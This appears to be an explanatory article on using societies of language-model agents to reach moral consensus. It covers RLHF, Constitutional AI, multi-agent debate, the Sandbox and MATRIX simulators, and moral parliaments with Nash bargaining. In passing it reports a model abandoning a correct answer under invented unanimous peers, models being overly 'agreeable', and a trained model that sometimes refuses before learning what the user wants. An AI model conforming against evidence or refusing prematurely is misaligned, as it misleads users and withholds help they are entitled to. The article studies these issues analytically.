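# Simulated societies of AI agents as a route to moral consensus

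## What a simulated moral consensus is and where the idea comes from

A simulated moral consensus is agreement on a moral question among several artificial intelligence (AI) programs that exchange messages. Researchers give the programs a dilemma, let them argue, bargain or criticise one another's answers, and check whether they reach the same verdict. The verdict, or the discussion that led to it, can then serve as training material for another AI model or as advice on the dilemma. The groups range from two copies of one program to a hundred or more, and the experiments date from 2023 onwards.

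The programs are language models, which predict how a text continues, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first pretrain a model on a vast amount of text, often trillions of tokens, mostly from the web. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, more specific set of examples to turn it into an assistant that answers questions.

An agent is a language model run with its own instructions, and usually a memory, so that it can act and exchange messages. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "harness" for the code that assembles the model's input, handles its output and keeps this loop going without a person at the keyboard. The instructions often include a persona, a written description of a character, role or aim for the agent to adopt. In the textbook's exercise on a simulated town,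 the persona gives a name, age, traits and way of life, and the harness inserts it into every prompt. Changing one word of a persona can alter how the agent behaves. A population of agents can therefore run on one model and differ only in the text each receives.

### Training from human feedback and from written principles

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, including text that is cruel or false. The usual remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI applied to GPT-3. The researchers hired 40 contractors to write good answers to a range of prompts, then fine-tuned the model on those answers. Next, the contractors ranked alternative answers from the model, and the rankings were used to train a second model, the reward model, to predict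 which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, the language model produced answers, the reward model scored them, and the training algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The contractors preferred a model trained with this method that had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues said the method fits a model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and the researchers, and not to human values in any wider sense.

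In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic reduced the need for human judgements by replacing human labels for harmfulness with about ten principles written in ordinary English. In the first stage, they sent harmful requests to a model trained only to be helpful. When asked for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the model gave it. They then prompted the model to criticise its answer under one of the principles, and to rewrite the answer accordingly. After several rounds with randomly drawn principles, they fine-tuned the model on the final revisions. In the second stage, called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model compared pairs of answers and picked the one that better fitted a principle. The researchers used these choices, along with human labels for helpfulness, to train the model that supplied the reward.

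People still choose the values in this scheme, but they now express them in ten sentences. Bai and colleagues described their selection as fairly ad hoc and wanted a larger set of stakeholders to redo it. In Constitutional AI, a single model writes an answer, criticizes it and revises it, without disputing the criticism. A simulated society spreads the same kind of exchange over many agents.

### Why put models in company

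The motive for having AI agents interact comes from how people learn norms. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (Kelly, Westra and Setman, 2025) defines norms as the social rules that mark out what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden. Humans begin to pick up and enforce their community's norms at an early age, without being given a list of ranked answers. *Training Socially Aligned Language Models on Simulated Social Interactions* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with language models, which learn to recite a body of text "in social isolation". According to the paper, this isolation leads to poor behaviour in unfamiliar cases and weak resistance to users who try to trick a model. The paper introduces a simulated society called Sandbox to supply the missing interaction.

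Another, more practical motive is that human labelling is expensive. The survey *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) argues that human labelling also gets less useful as models improve, because people find it harder to tell which of two expert-looking answers is better. The survey lists simulated social interaction among the possible substitutes.

The comparison with children is loose, however. A pretrained model is only partly isolated, because it has absorbed an enormous record of people praising, blaming and correcting one another. Van Duijn and colleagues caution that it is hard to tell which social behaviour in a simulation arose from the agents' interaction and which the model had already learnt in pretraining. Human feedback is also a form of social correction, as Anagnou and Salge (2026) concede in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, although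 it stops when training does. A simulation adds correction by other agents, which may all have the same pretraining, and this is much less than a child gets from family, school and neighbours.

### From debate about facts to debate about morals

The technique grew out of work on factual questions. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a contest in which two agents answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one agent proposes Alaska while the other proposes Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to assess the final point in dispute, without surveying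 every destination. The method depends on the claim that in such a contest "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

Irving and colleagues tested the game on images of handwritten digits, with a weak image classifier as the judge. When the competing agents chose which six pixels to reveal, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. Each digit has a right answer, however, and later the same year *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) raised the question of whether the central claim holds for statements that nobody can easily check.

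In this design the agents are opponents and a person decides. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, removed both features. Several copies of one model answered a question independently. Each copy then received the others' answers with an instruction to update its own, and after a few rounds the copies almost always converged. With three copies and two rounds, accuracy on arithmetic problems rose from 67.0% for a single copy to 81.8%. A majority vote among copies that never saw one another's work reached only 69.0%, so the gain came from the exchange rather than from the number of copies. On school mathematics the advantage over a vote was much smaller, 85% against 81%. In some problems every copy started out wrong and the group still reached the right answer.

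Du and colleagues also noticed that the models were rather "agreeable", perhaps because they were trained on human feedback. Prompts that made each copy more stubborn produced longer debates and better final answers. Even in arithmetic, where answers can be checked, quick agreement was weak evidence that an answer was correct.

Researchers then applied the method to questions with no answer key. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had models from three companies assign blame in everyday disputes posted online. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model with opposed personas bargain over dilemmas, and used the results to train the model further.

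### Three things that consensus can mean

Suppose Ana discovers that her friend's partner is unfaithful, and three agents have to judge whether she should tell the friend. All three answer that she should. The first argues that friends owe each other honesty. The second points out that the friend is about to buy a house with this man. The third, which answered last, writes that it agrees with the other two.

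The agents have reached the same verdict, but not for the same reasons. Most of the experiments count agreement on the verdict alone as moral consensus, because verdicts are easy to record and compare. If the house purchase fell through, the second agent's argument would be much weaker but the first agent's would still hold, so the group might disagree about a case that differs in one detail. The third agent has offered no reason that bears on Ana's situation.

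Sachdeva and van Nuenen measured how closely agreement on verdicts matched agreement on reasons. They used another model to label each explanation with up to five values, such as personal autonomy or honest communication. When two debaters agreed on who was to blame, their explanations had roughly three values out of five in common, more than when they disagreed. The measure is coarse, since two different models labelling the same explanation agreed on only three or four values. Shared verdicts therefore tend to come with shared reasons, but it is unclear from these figures how much of the remaining difference is real and how much comes from the labelling.

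Consensus can also mean that the group has reached the correct verdict, and this meaning is why the project is appealing. Neither of the other two meanings guarantees it. Anagnou and Salge discuss an experiment by Zhu and colleagues, who selected factual questions that a model answered correctly on its own and then showed it a list of invented participants who all gave the same wrong answer. In many cases the model switched to the wrong answer. If the participants had been real agents, an observer would have recorded a unanimous group. The observer can look up the answer to a factual question afterwards, but for Ana's question can only examine how the agreement came about.

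### Training data or a decision

How much an error matters depends on how the agreement is used. A simulated society can produce training data. The agents discuss thousands of cases in advance, and developers fine-tune a model on the records. The model then answers users alone. A simulated society can also decide cases as they arise, as in proposals for moral parliaments, where delegates speak for rival moral theories. Du and colleagues saw from the start that their debates could serve either purpose.

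Some systems combine the two. *Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-Based Social Scene Simulation* describes MATRIX, in which a model plays all the parts in a scene to work out the social consequences of an answer before giving it. Pang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on these simulations so that it could answer at normal speed without running them.

A group that decides cases one at a time is slow and expensive because every question needs a full discussion, but it leaves a transcript that the person affected can read and contest. With training, the time and expense come at the start. Training also turns a bad agreement into a disposition of the model. If the simulated agents were too quick to advise disclosure, the trained model may give that advice to everyone in Ana's position, and no user will see the discussion it came from.

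### Conventions, norms and values

A group of agents may come to share a convention, a norm or a value, and which of these they share affects how much moral weight their agreement can carry.

A convention is a pattern of behaviour that people or agents follow because others do, where another pattern would have worked as well. The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard account in 1969. Eating and sleeping are not conventions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even though everybody does them. A convention solves a coordination problem, in which the members of a group gain by matching one another and have several ways to do it. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) gives the example of greetings. Some groups bow and others shake hands, and either works as long as the group settles on one.

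A norm is a shared rule about what ought to be done, usually backed by approval or sanction. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Norms in the Wild*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri holds that people prefer to follow such a rule on condition that they expect others to follow it and believe that others think it should be followed.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen treat values as the principles that guide moral judgement. An individual can hold a value independently of others. An agent has a value commitment when it prioritises a value, such as benevolence or security, in every interaction.

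All three could appear among Ana's advisers. If they always state the verdict first and the reason second, they are following a convention, since the reverse order would work equally well. If over many cases they come to share the rule that one must warn a friend who is about to make a large commitment, and they criticise any agent whose advice departs from it, that rule is a norm. The first agent's ranking of honesty above sparing feelings is a value commitment, and it will also affect that agent's advice on whether to write a flattering reference for a poor employee.

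Researchers can't tell from the wording of a verdict which of these produced it. "She should tell her friend" sounds like a moral rule even when two agents are repeating whatever the first speaker said, in which case a first speaker with the opposite view would have produced the opposite consensus. To find out, researchers have to intervene, for example by changing the speaking order or by moving one agent into a new group to see whether it keeps its priority. For norms, Anagnou and Salge propose removing the agents' means of rewarding or punishing one another and checking whether the pattern persists.

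Scholars disagree about where to draw the line between norms and conventions. In the naming game, pairs of agents earn points for choosing the same name, and the agents settle on a shared one. Anagnou and Salge count that name as a norm because each agent can affect the other's score. On Lewis's account it is a convention, and nothing about the name itself makes it more correct than the alternatives.

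Testing each agent separately will not settle the matter either. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that a group's behaviour cannot be reliably inferred from its individual members. They also argue that existing simulations have only some of the features of a society, among which they count independent objectives and large scale. Experiments therefore still need to answer three questions. Can interaction produce moral agreement among agents that began by disagreeing? What does a group settle on when none of its agents holds a value of its own? If every agent does hold values, do those values keep the group's conclusions stable, or does the group drift anyway?

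## A simulated society that trains a model: Sandbox and MATRIX

Sandbox was the first full attempt to get moral training data from a society of agents. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society*, had agents answer risky questions, comment on one another's answers and revise them. They then trained a small model on the records. The work dates from 2023, and its models and scores are out of date. OpenAI shut down text-davinci-003, one of the models used as agents, in January 2024. The design is still worth studying in detail because later systems reuse parts of it and because it raises the question, common to all of them, of who supplies the moral standard.

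### How Sandbox works

Liu and colleagues built three societies, each with 100 agents on a ten-by-ten grid. Every agent ran on text-davinci-002 in one society, text-davinci-003 in another and GPT-4 in the third. The agents discussed 9,662 questions from a dataset that Anthropic had published for training assistants on human feedback. Liu and colleagues call these questions controversial, but most people would agree on how to answer the example they give, which asks how to steal money from a cash register without getting caught.

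The agents have no personas. The prompt for a draft answer contains the agent's number (from 1 to 100), its earlier answer to a similar question, and the new question. Agents in the same society therefore differ only in their number, place on the grid and memory.

Liu and colleagues call the exchange between agents Back-Scatter. When an agent receives a question, the program searches the agent's memory for the most similar question the agent has answered and, if the match is close enough, adds the old answer to the prompt to keep the new one consistent with it. The agent writes a draft. The program then picks some other agents, near or far on the grid, and sends them the question and the draft. Each returns two ratings from 1 to 7, with reasons. One rating is for alignment with "shared social values" and the other is for engagement, meaning how much the rater would like to keep talking to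 this agent. The first agent uses these comments to revise its draft and stores the new version in its memory. Observer agents, which run on ChatGPT and have no memory, rate both the draft and the revision.

The simulation stops when the product of the average alignment rating and the average engagement rating no longer rises. For example, if alignment averages 5 and engagement averages 4, the product is 20. If the agents then become more careful but duller, and the averages move to 6 and 3, the product falls to 18, which doesn't count as progress. Liu and colleagues call the end point Pareto optimality, the economists' term for a state in which one measure can't improve without another getting worse, but a plateau in the product is a looser condition.

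Sandbox also assumes moral consensus, in the sense used here, rather than measuring it. According to the paper, each stored answer "reflects a group consensus rather than an individual opinion". But the program never prompts the neighbours to say whether they accept the revised answer, and the stopping rule does not require any two agents to give the same verdict.

### From the records to a trained model

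The three societies produced 169,000 training samples. Liu and colleagues use them to train a model in three stages, a procedure they call Stable Alignment. In the imitation stage, the model trains on several rated answers to the same question and learns to favour the best. In the self-criticism stage, it learns to write the kind of comments that the peers wrote. In the realignment stage, the prompt contains a bad answer, and the model learns to criticise it and produce a better one. According to the project's public code repository, *Stable Alignment* (by the account agi-templar), 48,800 of the samples are for imitation, 94,600 (more than half) for self-criticism and 25,600 for realignment.

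The self-criticism stage uses ordinary fine-tuning. For the other two, Liu and colleagues designed a contrastive loss. A loss is the number that training tries to make small, and theirs is

J = J_best + λ Σ max(J_best − J_i + (r_best − r_i)M, 0)

The calculation covers a small batch of answers to one question. r_i is the rating of answer i, and r_best is the highest rating in the batch. J_i is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on answer i, which is high when the model gives that answer a low probability, and J_best is the loss on the top-rated answer. The constant M converts a gap in ratings into a required gap in losses, and λ sets the weight of the penalties. The sum includes every answer except the best. A penalty drops to zero once the model makes the worse answer sufficiently less likely than the best one.

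Liu and colleagues recommend a λ of 0.2 and batches of four. The ratings and losses in the following batch are invented, and M is 1 to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Answer | Rating | Loss | J_best − J_i + (r_best − r_i)M | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (best) | 6 | 2.0 | | |
| B | 5 | 3.5 | 2.0 − 3.5 + 1 = −0.5 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 2.5 | 2.0 − 2.5 + 3 = 2.5 | 2.5 |
| D | 2 | 1.5 | 2.0 − 1.5 + 4 = 4.5 | 4.5 |

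The penalties add up to 7.0, so J = 2.0 + 0.2 × 7.0 = 3.4. Answer D has the largest penalty because the model currently gives the worst answer a higher probability than the best one. Training lowers J by making A more likely and C and D less likely. It doesn't push B down because B's probability is already far enough below A's.

The training command in the repository sets M to 10. With that value, the penalties for B, C and D become 8.5, 29.5 and 40.5, and J rises to 17.7. Since losses for fluent text are usually in the low single digits, the penalties would rarely reach zero. The rating gaps would then only add a constant to J, which does not affect the direction of training, and the ratings would matter only for picking the best answer. It is unclear whether the real training behaved this way, because the paper's pseudo-code differs from the formula. The pseudo-code averages the differences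 before cutting them off at zero, which gives 2.43 for the batch above instead of 3.4.

### What the scores measure

They trained Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA with seven billion parameters that Stanford researchers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. People then scored its answers for alignment from 1 to 10 on two sets of 200 questions. The standard set contains plain questions. The adversarial set adds a bad answer to the end of each question, to imitate a user who tries to mislead the model.

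| Training | Standard test | Adversarial test |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, no Sandbox data | 5.49 | 2.52 |
| Fine-tuning on the good answers only | 6.31 | 3.49 |
| DPO (learns from pairs of answers) | 6.54 | 5.83 |
| RRHF (learns from ranked answers) | 6.40 | 6.24 |
| Stable Alignment, imitation only | 6.43 | 6.27 |
| Stable Alignment, imitation and self-criticism | 6.56 | 6.59 |
| Stable Alignment, all three stages | 7.35 | 8.23 |
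| ChatGPT, for reference | 7.72 | 8.43 |

Stable Alignment beats every rival and comes close to ChatGPT. But DPO and RRHF also learned from Sandbox data, so their lower scores are evidence for Stable Alignment's training method, not for the value of the simulated society. With imitation alone, Stable Alignment is level with RRHF. Most of its lead on the adversarial test comes from realignment, which raises the score from 6.59 to 8.23. Realignment samples put a bad answer in the prompt and ask for a better one. The adversarial test also puts a bad answer in the prompt, so the model had practised the form of the test, though not its questions. The skill is useful, but the score doesn't show how well the model would resist other kinds of attack.

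Stable Alignment's lead over RRHF was mostly smaller on tests whose topics the simulation did not cover. It picked the moral action in a short story 78% of the time, compared with 74% for RRHF, and scored 65% to RRHF's 63% on a test about duties. The widest gap, 53% to 38%, was on a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, which is not mainly a moral matter.

Liu and colleagues also asked crowd workers to compare answers side by side, collecting 1,000 judgements for each pair of methods on each test set. Stable Alignment won more than half of the time against every method except ChatGPT. The workers judged it better than or tied with ChatGPT in 66% of comparisons on the standard set and 69% on the adversarial set. In a separate survey, 206 participants in the United States rated its harmlessness at 5.52 out of 7, close to ChatGPT's 5.69 and well above the 4.25 for the model fine-tuned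 on good answers only. They also rated it more engaging than ChatGPT (4.68 against 4.15), probably in part because it seldom opened with a reminder that it was an AI language model.

### Did norms emerge?

Sandbox's designers wrote down in advance what the agents' discussion should arrive at, although the paper presents social norms as emerging from that discussion. A hidden rule gives the agents an incentive to improve their ratings. The observers' ratings, which go into the training data, come from ChatGPT, a model that OpenAI had already trained on human feedback. The prompt that asks peers for an alignment rating describes an aligned answer as harmless, unbiased, honest and helpful. The instructions to the human judges at the end repeat these criteria almost word for word, so a high score shows that the trained model meets the designers' standard. Liu and colleagues in effect concede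 that the rule sets the direction when they remark that others can adapt it to different requirements.

The society could still have helped the model learn that standard better. In an experiment reported in the appendix, Liu and colleagues generated data from a simulation with only one social agent, then trained the same model on it. The model scored 7.22 on the standard test, against 7.35 with the full society and 5.49 with no Sandbox data. A single agent thus accounts for 1.73 of the 1.86 points gained, or about 93%. The society made more difference on a test with prompts designed to provoke toxic language, where higher scores are better. The model scored 10.6 without Sandbox data, 11.5 with one agent and 13.7 with the society. The paper gives no single-agent score for the adversarial test, where the society might have mattered most.

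Most of the gain probably came from training a weaker model on the output of stronger ones. Liu and colleagues kept LLaMA out of the simulation because models can deteriorate when they train on their own output. In these stages, LLaMA therefore learned only from text generated by GPT-4 and its predecessors.

A hundred copies of one model are also a poor source of independent opinion. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) warns that the output of language models tends to lack the variety found in human populations, so a pattern in a simulated group may be an artefact of the model. In Sandbox, the neighbouring agent that approves of a draft runs on the same model as the agent that wrote it.

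Anagnou and Salge use a stricter test for whether a group has a norm. Besides the test of removing rewards and punishments, they require that similar groups can settle on different patterns. They contrast norms with the race among trading firms to react to prices faster than their rivals. A new cable between Chicago and New York cut a signal's round trip from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links then cut it to 8.5. Every firm was responding to the others, but the race could only end at the greatest possible speed. They call this social scaffolding, meaning a regularity that interaction sustains but whose outcome is fixed in advance by the structure.

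Sandbox looks more like the race than like a norm. Its scoring pushes every society towards high alignment and high engagement, as the prompts define them. If one society had settled on giving frank advice to burglars, Liu and colleagues would have recorded a low score rather than a different norm. Anagnou and Salge say that work on agents with built-in norms studies "the norms we put in", and much the same is true of Sandbox.

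However, a society could contribute by deciding how the abstract words "harmless" and "honest" apply. The two conflict when Ana asks whether to tell her friend about the unfaithful partner, since honesty favours telling and the news will hurt. If several Sandbox societies with the same rule discussed her case and each settled on its own stable answer, that would be good evidence that the discussion had added something beyond the rule. Liu and colleagues did not run this comparison.

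Even then, the agents might only be following habits from pretraining. *Reading the Room* (2026) examines agents designed to attend to a community's feedback and sanctions. It suggests that they may follow patterns the underlying model already produces fluently more closely than what the community actually enforces. Such an agent would do well in Sandbox, where the rule rewards conduct familiar from training, and badly in a community with unusual norms.

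Liu and colleagues list several limits of their work. The simulation handles only text, so gestures and other non-verbal cues are missing. It treats social norms as static, although they change over time. The experiments are almost entirely in English. Simulations with publicly available models may mostly reflect mainstream judgements, and Liu and colleagues suggest that representing some minorities would require models trained on data from their communities. In the preprint, they add that the data may inherit the biases of the models behind the agents. Although the method is inspired by conversation, the trained model answers one question at a time and sometimes refuses before finding out what the user wants.

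### MATRIX: one model plays every part

MATRIX, a simulator by Pang and colleagues, replaces Sandbox's persistent society with a short scene written for each question, and one model plays every part. Sandbox agents give their opinions on an answer, whereas MATRIX characters act out what would happen if somebody followed it.

Pang and colleagues illustrate this with the question of how to steal money from a bank. A model without safety training first answers with a list that includes robbery, card skimming and online fraud. The model then creates a robber, a bank employee and a police officer, each with traits and a social position. It breaks the answer down into steps for the robber to carry out. The robber studies the bank's security and tries to get into the vault, the employee tries to talk him out of it, and the police investigate. A scene can also contain objects whose state changes,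 such as a bank.

Another instance of the same model, the modulator, rejects actions that are impossible or contradict earlier events. It also decides which characters would notice an action, so they can keep secrets from one another. After each feasible action, it writes a short critique of the possible harm. The scene ends when the characters have nothing more to do, or earlier if the modulator judges that the user's next step makes no sense. In the experiments, a scene had at most four roles and twelve interactions. The modulator sums up the consequences, and the model uses the summary to revise its first answer. In this case it concludes that a robbery could endanger lives, traumatise staff and customers, and damage trust in banks.

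Simulating a scene is slow. In one test on a small model, the average answer took 3.5 seconds without MATRIX, 342 seconds with it, and 6 seconds after fine-tuning on the revised answers and the scenes. Including the scenes in the training data was important. A version trained only on harmless answers lost much of its ability to run further simulations, while a version trained on helpful answers, harmless answers and scenes could use MATRIX to improve again.

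Pang and colleagues say that MATRIX only activates knowledge of social norms that the model picked up in pretraining, which is a more modest claim about the origin of the values than Liu and colleagues make. The designers still influence the values, because the prompt for each critique asks whether the event does harm or conflicts with "societal values". The prompt doesn't define those values, so the model has to supply them. If the pretraining data are wrong about whom an action hurts, or leave a group out, the scene will probably be wrong in the same way.

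The method also depends on the model playing its parts convincingly. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) gives agents value profiles based on an international survey and finds that in nearly half of cases they fail to show those values within the first two conversations. The roles in MATRIX are simpler, and a police officer who disapproves of robbery is easy to play. A character with unfamiliar values would be harder to play, such as a religious believer whose objection to a medical treatment rarely appeared in the model's training data.

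### The theorem and the ratings

Pang and colleagues back MATRIX with a theorem. It compares the method with the procedure in Constitutional AI, where the model criticises its answer under a fixed principle. Call an answer aligned if it is both harmless and helpful. Let ξ be the highest probability, across all questions, that revision under the fixed principle gives an aligned answer. The theorem states that MATRIX does at least as well on every question if

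√ξ < 1 − √(1 − e^(−λ))

The λ here comes from the second of three assumptions Pang and colleagues make, and is unrelated to the λ in Stable Alignment. The first assumption is that all the critiques from a scene together work at least as well as any one of them alone. The second is that the critiques are stable, which roughly means that single critiques do not fall too far short of the whole set, with λ as the limit on the average shortfall. The third is that MATRIX has some minimum chance of producing an aligned answer to any question.

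Pang and colleagues' experiments support the first assumption. MATRIX won only slightly more than half of its comparisons with a single interaction, but over 70% with more than four. They also consider the inequality easy to satisfy, because a general principle gives an unaligned model little guidance on a specific case.

An example makes the condition look much harder to meet. Suppose every critique, used alone, leads to an aligned answer 90% of the time. For long scenes, the second assumption then requires λ to be at least ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105, and the inequality holds only if ξ is below about 0.47. If single critiques succeed 60% of the time, ξ has to be below about 0.14. The theorem therefore applies only where the fixed principle is already much weaker than one simulated critique. Because ξ is the principle's best result on any question, a single question on which it nearly always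 succeeds breaks the condition. The proof also lets the number of interactions grow without limit, whereas the experiments stopped at twelve.

The case for MATRIX thus rests on the experiments. With GPT-4 as the judge, a fine-tuned model with 30 billion parameters won 89% of comparisons against the fixed-principle method on one set of 100 questions and lost 5%. Against Stable Alignment it won 80% and lost 4%. This second result is little evidence about the full version of Stable Alignment. Pang and colleagues could not get its training code, so they fine-tuned on the highest-rated answers and left out the contrastive loss. They also used their own unaligned base model for the peer ratings. Both results call for some caution because the judge was a model. *SOTOPIA-π* (2024) found that language models overestimate the abilities of agents trained on social interactions that a language model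 had rated.

The human ratings avoid that problem. Pang and colleagues showed 35 volunteers 25 harmful questions each, with unlabelled answers from GPT-4 and a fine-tuned MATRIX model with 13 billion parameters. Across the 875 ratings, the volunteers favoured the MATRIX model overall. They had first read a scoring guide and OpenAI's usage policy, so here too the standard came from outside the simulation.

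The sample answers suggest what the volunteers may have been rewarding. Asked how to burn a car to destroy evidence, GPT-4 declined in one sentence. A larger MATRIX model also declined, but mentioned the legal consequences, the risk of the fire spreading and the option of consulting a lawyer. People may well prefer the longer refusal. The ratings are therefore good evidence that simulated consequences help a small model explain a refusal, but weak evidence that the model had better moral judgement than GPT-4 on questions where reasonable people disagree.

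### What later work kept

Within months, members of the MATRIX group built a larger simulator with the same name but without the moral purpose, described in *Synthesizing Post-Training Data for LLMs through Multi-Agent Simulation* (Tang, Pang and colleagues, 2024). It has 1,000 agents based on anonymised profiles from the social network X, and sorts similar agents into 200 groups, each with its own modulator. The agents pursue life goals, and the program turns their situations into realistic requests, such as an IT manager's question about a data analysis course. On two tests of general helpfulness, a model trained on 20,000 of these examples beat Meta's own version, which had been trained on more than ten million. The simulated society is useful here because it produces varied situations, and its members don't need to agree about anything.

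Like Sandbox, *SOTOPIA-π* has one model rate interactions and another learn from the best of them. It trains agents in social skill, measured by whether they achieve their goals in a conversation, but the trained agents also became safer. In their negotiation training, Anantaprayoon and colleagues kept the moral dilemmas but reduced the society to two copies of one model.

*From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) proposes moving social learning into pretraining. It argues that models currently absorb a jumble of perspectives in pretraining and that developers add values only afterwards, when it may be too late for those values to become deeply embedded. It suggests rewriting pretraining data as scripted dialogues in which the model's "I" appears as a student, peer or family member. This keeps the analogy with a child's upbringing but loses the live exchange, because people or programs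 would write the scripts beforehand.

In Sandbox, a whole society shapes one model. Zheng, Hsing and colleagues do the reverse in *Alignment Propagation*. They fine-tune one "seed" agent to cooperate and let its behaviour spread to untrained agents, through group discussion in one game and negotiation in pairs in another. The approach is appealing because nobody can retrain every agent in an open network. The designers still set the standard, because they decide what the seed agent learns.

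## Delegates for rival moral theories: moral parliaments and simulated bargaining

Sandbox and MATRIX train a model towards a standard their designers chose beforehand. A moral parliament is a method for someone who doesn't know which standard is right. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, and learning more facts may not resolve it. Ana could know everything about her friend's relationship and still not know whether honesty matters more than sparing the friend pain.

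Bostrom (2009) described the moral parliament in a blog post, *Moral uncertainty*, as a metaphor that he and his colleague Toby Ord had not yet fully worked out. A person gives each moral theory a credence, the probability that it is correct. Each theory then gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its credence. The delegates bargain for one another's support on various issues and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides.

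In Bostrom's example, someone has 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise total happiness. The parliament would mostly serve the person's own interests, but the utilitarian delegates could give way on most issues in return for support on the few they consider most important. The person might then donate part of their income to research on existential risks and otherwise live selfishly.

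### Four ways to choose a dinner

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) sets out the proposal in more detail and compares it with its rivals. Its main example is Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She divides her credence among four moral theories.

| Theory | Kira's credence | Permitted dinners |
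|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare counts | 40% | Pork pie |
| The welfare of pigs counts too, but not that of clams | 30% | Linguine |
| The welfare of all animals counts | 10% | Curry |
| Eating pork is forbidden | 20% | Linguine, curry |

If Kira follows the theory she finds most probable, she orders the pie. But under this rule, someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism, spread evenly over ten versions of it, and 10% in egoism would have to act as an egoist, because each version of utilitarianism gets only 9%. If Kira picks the dinner most likely to be permissible, she orders the linguine, which has a 50% chance. That rule ignores how much is at stake. Under the theory in the first row, Kira loses only a little pleasure by choosing wrongly, while under the others a wrong choice may mean slaughtering a creature that matters morally or breaking an absolute ban.

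The most widely defended rule, maximising expected choiceworthiness, does take the stakes into account. Choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for an option according to a given theory. Kira would multiply each theory's score for a dinner by her credence in the theory, add up the results and order the dinner with the highest total, probably the curry. This requires a common scale for all four theories, and philosophers disagree about whether one exists. The rule is also prone to what philosophers call fanaticism. Suppose Kira gives a tiny credence to a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a person. There are so many insects that this theory could determine most of her decisions.

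Newberry and Ord's parliament would have 100 members, divided into blocs of 40, 30, 10 and 20. They recommend a procedure called proportional chances voting, in which an option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning. A bloc with 51 seats could ignore everyone else under ordinary voting, but this procedure gives it a reason to offer even a small group a compromise, because the small group's favourite might otherwise win. The delegates believe this lottery will decide the outcome and bargain accordingly, but the parliament actually adopts the option with the most votes, so Kira avoids the risk of an option that hardly anyone supports.

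Newberry and Ord think Kira's parliament would most plausibly settle on the curry, which few delegates rank first but none strongly opposes. They reach this verdict by imagining the negotiation, since the example has no numbers for calculating the outcome.

The parliament limits fanaticism because each theory's number of delegates depends only on the credence given to it. Delegates for the insect theory get no extra seats even if they regard every decision as a potential catastrophe. They can concentrate their bargaining power on some issues only by giving it up on others.

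### The bargain as a formula

To get definite answers, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, dropped the voting and kept the bargaining. They used a solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining between people. With two theories, it selects the option a that maximises

(u₁(a) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(a) − d₂)^p₂

Here u₁(a) is the value of option a according to the first theory, and p₁ is the credence in that theory. The disagreement point, d, is the outcome if the bargaining fails, so each bracket is one theory's gain over that outcome. The whole expression is called the Nash product. Options that are worse than d according to either theory are excluded.

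Suppose Ana's credence is divided between a theory of honesty and a theory of kindness. She can tell her friend tonight (A), give her friend's partner a week to confess (B), or stay silent and support her friend (C). If the delegates for the two theories can't agree, she will avoid her friend, which has a value of zero under both theories. The numbers are invented.

| Option | Gain for honesty | Gain for kindness | Sum | Product, equal credences | Product, credences 0.8 and 0.2 |
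|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: tell her tonight | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10 | 6.3 |
| B: give him a week | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 5.0 |
| C: stay silent | 1 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 1.6 |

A has the highest sum, which represents expected choiceworthiness when credences are equal and the theories share a scale. With equal credences, B has the highest product. (Exponents of 0.5 would turn each product into its square root without changing the order.) If Ana is 80% confident in honesty, A has the highest weighted product, at 6.3 to B's 5. B's is the highest of the three when her credence in honesty is between about 27% and 70%.

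Expected choiceworthiness would never select B, whatever Ana's credences and the exchange rate between the theories, because B beats A only if kindness weighs at least 1.25 times as much as honesty, and beats C only if kindness weighs no more than honesty. Newberry and Ord make the same point with a diagram and conclude that the rule tends towards extreme options and has trouble finding compromises.

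Inflated claims also don't affect how the product ranks the options. If every number in the kindness column is multiplied by 1,000, the sum switches to C, by 9,001 to 5,005 for B, and it would favour C even if Ana had only 1% credence in kindness. But all three products grow by the same factor, so their order stays the same. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, use this property to argue that a religion that promises to save souls from eternal damnation should not get all the donations of someone who barely believes in it.

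### What happens if the bargaining fails

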